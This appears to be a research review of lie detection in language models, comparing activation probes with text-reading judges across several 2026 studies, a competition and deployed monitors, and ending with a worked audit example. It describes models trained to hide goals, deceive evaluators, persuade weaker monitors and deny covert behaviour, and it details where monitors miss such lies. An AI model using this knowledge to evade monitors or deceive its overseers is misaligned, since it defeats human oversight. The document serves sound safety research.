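| Apollo on trained models | 0.52 | 95% | 94.8% |

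When a model has been trained to hide something, a low score from either probe is almost no evidence that its answer is honest. But a detector that catches 31% of lies could still help an auditor who has other tools, so the weak hope remains plausible.

### FAR.AI's case for reading activations

In March 2026, *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* explained why FAR.AI expects more from activations than from text. The team worries about a model that deceives its evaluators, gets released, and then does harm, for example by poisoning the training data of later models. With a reliable lie detector, developers could find such failures during testing, change the training and try again, whereas they might otherwise get only one chance.

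Monitoring a model by reading its text requires a second model that is both trustworthy and capable. FAR.AI built one monitor that was accurate except on its own dangerous transcripts, which it always marked as safe. The team also built a model whose excuses for bad code persuaded a weaker monitor. Sometimes the text contains no evidence. A third model always used the word "incidentally" when answering physics questions, and convincingly denied having this aim.

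FAR.AI argues that a model probably has to represent the truth internally to deceive selectively and keep its story consistent. A probe can read that representation with little compute and without a stronger model as supervisor. A linear probe also has no goals that a deceptive model could appeal to.

The team also mentions an Anthropic exercise in which auditors with only text access failed to find a model's hidden misbehaviour. But Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the auditors who succeeded had the model's training data as well as its weights. The exercise therefore doesn't show how much the activations helped.

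The best reply to FAR.AI is that even if models represent the truth internally, a given probe may not read that representation. Cooney and colleagues' activation probes lost much of their accuracy on trained models, while a judge that read those models' written reasoning did far better. FAR.AI anticipated part of this problem. A language model used as a judge starts with broad knowledge of the world, while a probe learns only from its training examples. The team called for experiments with much larger and more varied datasets to test whether probes can overcome this limitation.

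### Comparisons with judges that read text

Cooney and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro as a judge, which read each transcript and the model's reasoning but not the system prompt. It counted an answer as a lie if its confidence was at least 8 out of 10. On the trained models, its balanced accuracy was 0.82, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for the other detectors.

Part of this advantage came from the researchers' selection of answers based on the reasoning behind them. Even so, the judge's miss rate and false positive rate averaged 18%. It would probably do worse on lies that leave no trace in the reasoning.

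Hopkins and colleagues got better results by asking Qwen3-235B, a large model with no special training, whether transcripts of answers contained lies. Its AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma 3 27B's ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the prompt and the kind of lie. Models of all sizes did better when asked about another AI than about themselves, perhaps because a model playing a role tends to stay in character.

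The figures for Qwen are less impressive than they look, because GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the same transcripts, along with information about the right answers. It would rarely have flagged a lie that no reader of the text could recognise. In some scenarios, the system prompt also explicitly told the model to lie, which makes detection trivial for a judge that can see the prompt.

Aletheia's Quest, a public competition with 19 teams in July 2026, compared the two approaches more directly. It tested lie detectors on models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. In one track, detectors could read the conversation, question the model and use a small judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the other, they could also use the internals of the model being tested.

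The research group EleutherAI led both tracks for most of the month. Its judge first answered the user's question without seeing the model's reply, then reduced the reply to a list of factual claims and decided whether any were deceptive. On the public validation sets, this method reached an average AUROC of 0.926 without internals and 0.945 with them. Another team overtook EleutherAI on the last day, with about 0.95 and 0.97. The organisers planned to use unreleased data to decide the final rankings.

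Activation probes contributed even less than the small difference between the tracks suggests. EleutherAI's entry with internals used the same judge and added the model's preference for "yes" or "no" when asked whether its reply was honest. It used a linear probe only when the conversation involved tools and the judge found no factual claim to check. The organisers' three probe baselines averaged 0.565 to 0.644, while their text judge averaged 0.758.

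Most of the competition's lies were probably false statements about the world, which a judge can check against its own knowledge. To test how much this helps, EleutherAI used the same denial of knowledge as the reply to 120 trivia questions. The denial was false for the 60 questions that Gemma 3 27B reliably answered correctly and true for the 60 it consistently got wrong. Three judges separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76.

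The judges seem to have assumed that Gemma knew what they knew. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer a question was enough to predict the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. When questions were matched on whether the judge knew the answer, the judges' ability to separate the denials was indistinguishable from chance. This shortcut works for trivia because language models learn from similar text. It wouldn't help with something only the monitored model knows, such as a goal it acquired in training.

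### What *Telling FIBS* adds

In October 2026, FAR.AI researchers published a much larger test of probes, *Telling FIBS*. They gave coding agents ordinary tasks and told some of them to complete a hidden second task. After each step, a probe read the model's activations while it answered an added question about its conduct. For comparison, other monitors read the transcript but not the agent's reasoning or system prompt.

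The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. The difference was larger at a strict threshold. On the largest Qwen model, at a 1% false positive rate, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps once the hidden task had begun than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model.

These results make probes look competitive for monitoring agents, and probes take far less compute to run. But the researchers set each threshold on the test data, so detection rates may be lower in use. The comparison also excluded judges that read the reasoning. Monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI did poorly because those companies' services blocked many requests.

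The study's title says that its probes "catch unverbalized deception", and three experiments bear on this claim. In the first, the researchers selected exam questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. Some replies followed the hint without mentioning it. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the best probes almost perfectly separated these replies from those that kept to the model's own answer.

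The second experiment used questions on which models developed in China often repeat official positions. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled these answers from their text, so a text judge would fail here only if it were censored in the same way.

The third experiment tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, and their AUROC was above 0.90 for five. Seven of the models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done worse on their trained models. More varied training data and subtracting the scores for "yes" and "no" replies probably helped. The test may also have been easier, because the researchers kept only lies that a monitor had flagged based on the model's reasoning and honest denials that it hadn't.

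That filter also limits the claim in the title. The models had stated these deceptions in their reasoning, and the researchers removed that reasoning before running the probe on the transcript. In the exam experiment, too, the models were allowed to mention the hint in their reasoning. The study shows that probes can detect a lie without access to the reasoning, which is valuable, but it does not show that they can detect lies that a model never spells out in its reasoning.

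### When text and activations fail separately

Such lies may become more common. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models write down less of their thinking, a text judge has less evidence, but a probe can still read the activations.

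A probe may fail on a lie that any careful reader would recognise. After the competition, EleutherAI ran five fixed linear probes on a wide range of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one.

Using a probe and a judge together helps most if they miss different lies. Suppose each misses 30% of lies. If their misses are independent, only 9% of lies get past both, but if they miss the same lies, 30% do. Assessors should therefore count the known lies that get past both methods. That count may still be too low, because test sets tend to leave out the best-hidden lies. Flagging an answer when either method flags it also increases false alarms, to as much as 2% if each method has a false positive rate of 1%.

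### Targeted probes, more layers and follow-up questions

One proposed improvement is to match the probe to a type of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* built probes for 16 types, such as evasion, bluff and forgery, and tested them on ten datasets. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, the 0.108 gain mentioned earlier. A single probe chosen for its overall performance reached only 0.721.

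The researchers chose those targeted probes after seeing the results, so the 0.797 partly reflects luck. When they chose a probe using half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it ranked first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On synthetic data with a known type of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types, but it was among the best three for only eight.

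Targeting therefore helps an assessor who knows what kind of lie to expect. Someone who doesn't know could run all 16 probes, but if each flagged 1% of honest answers independently, together they would flag about 15%. Many of these probes give similar scores, so the real figure would be lower, but the similarity also limits how many more lies they can catch than a single probe.

A detector could also read more layers. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to detect lies by four language models, giving them access to one more layer at a time. The layer closest to the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The detectors without layer access received little more than word counts and some output probabilities, so the 0.13 gain isn't evidence of an advantage over a capable text judge.

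Detectors that read every layer and had the most training data averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training, but only 0.67 on other kinds. Reading more layers made detection worse for one of those other kinds. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra information lets a detector fit its training examples too closely.

*Telling FIBS* had more success with richer probes. On Kimi K3, probes that combined information across layers and tokens reached an AUROC of 0.98 when monitoring agents, compared with 0.89 for averaged linear probes. On the other larger models, all the designs were within 0.05 of each other. The difference between the two studies may come from the training data. Goyal and colleagues used at most 3,000 transcripts of one kind of lie, whereas performance in *Telling FIBS* was still improving at about 153,000 varied examples. Richer probes seem more promising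 with a large, varied training set than with a small, uniform one.

Follow-up questions have a mixed record. Did-You-Lie kept more of its accuracy on Cooney and colleagues' trained models than the other activation-based detector did, but the competition's version averaged an AUROC of only 0.565. In *Telling FIBS*, the choice of question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by no more than 0.06 on Qwen models with at least 9 billion. In long agent runs, the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to avoid false positives, and an auditor won't always know which question to ask.

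EleutherAI suggests using several narrow probes, such as one for factual errors and another for whether the model changed its mind partway through. A text judge could then decide when each signal is relevant. Cooney and colleagues would like to train detectors on many different model organisms. Both ideas address unfamiliar lies, but neither group has tested its proposal.

### Accuracy on more capable models

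Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and found that lie detection improved clearly but unevenly with capability. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a model's place on a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector. A correlation of 1 would mean that lies were always easier to detect in the more capable of any two models. Did-You-Lie's results varied most around the trend.

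*Telling FIBS* found a similar pattern, with every probe doing far worse on the smallest model of each family. This is likely because more capable models represent more clearly whether their answers are honest. They may also follow prompts more consistently, which would make prompted lies easier to separate from honest answers but wouldn't help detect other lies.

Cooney and colleagues tested only prompted lies, and they didn't instruct the models to keep the lie out of their reasoning. A more capable model might be better at keeping it out, which would make the lie harder for a text judge to detect.

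### Monitors already in use

Developers already use activations to monitor their models, mostly in line with the weak hope. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system whose first layer is activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response.

When a system combines probes with a reviewer, a low score is much riskier if it means the answer goes unreviewed. Suppose the probes catch 70% of lies and the reviewer catches 90% of those it reads. If the reviewer reads only flagged answers, the system catches 63% of lies. If it reads every answer and its misses are independent of the probes' misses, the system catches 97%.

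Anthropic is also developing tools that translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

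A description gives an auditor more to check than a single score does. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind, though Lindsey reports that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

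### Reading one low score

Suppose an auditor asks a model whether it has learned to favour one supplier's products. The model says it hasn't, and a probe gives the denial a score of 0.08, well below the 0.6 threshold for flagging a lie. The auditor had already put the chance of a lie at 20%, based on other evidence. The probe's developer reports that the probe misses 10% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers. Taken at face value, these rates mean that a score below the threshold reduces the chance of a lie to about 2.5%.

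The auditor first asks how the developer labelled the lies. The probe flagged 180 of 200 supposed lies, but for 40 of the 180 there is no evidence that the model knew its answer was false. Excluding those 40, the probe missed 20 of the remaining 160, or 12.5%.

Next, the auditor checks the threshold. The developer measured the 10% miss rate at a lower threshold than the 0.6 now in use, where the probe misses 30% of the verified lies. Small changes in the threshold can matter a great deal, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' tests on agents. The auditor also asks how many known lies score as low as 0.08. If almost none do, this score is better evidence against a lie than just being below the threshold, but only for lies like those in the test.

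The test lies are trivia answers from a model told to lie, whereas the auditor is asking about a habit the model may have acquired in training. In the closest available result, Did-You-Lie missed about 69% of the lies told by Cooney and colleagues' trained models. The auditor should also find out whether the model favours the supplier only with certain customers, because a denial made in another situation might be sincere.

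Finally, the auditor asks whether anyone used the probe's scores to choose this answer, select this version of the model, or train the model. If so, the probe's miss rate on ordinary lies may no longer apply. In the worst case, the model's lies almost always score low, so a low score is almost no evidence of honesty.

| Miss rate the auditor uses | Chance that the denial is a lie |
|---|---|
| 10%, as reported | 2.5% |
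| 12.5%, after removing doubtful labels | 3.1% |
| 30%, at the threshold in use | 7.0% |
| 69%, for denials by trained models | 15% |
| Close to 100%, after selection by score | About 20% |

If nobody selected by score, the auditor is left with a chance of about 15%, which is too high to drop the question. The next step is to give the model purchasing tasks in which the supplier's name shouldn't matter, and swap the names between otherwise identical products. If the model's recommendation follows the name, the auditor has found the behaviour, however low the denial scored.
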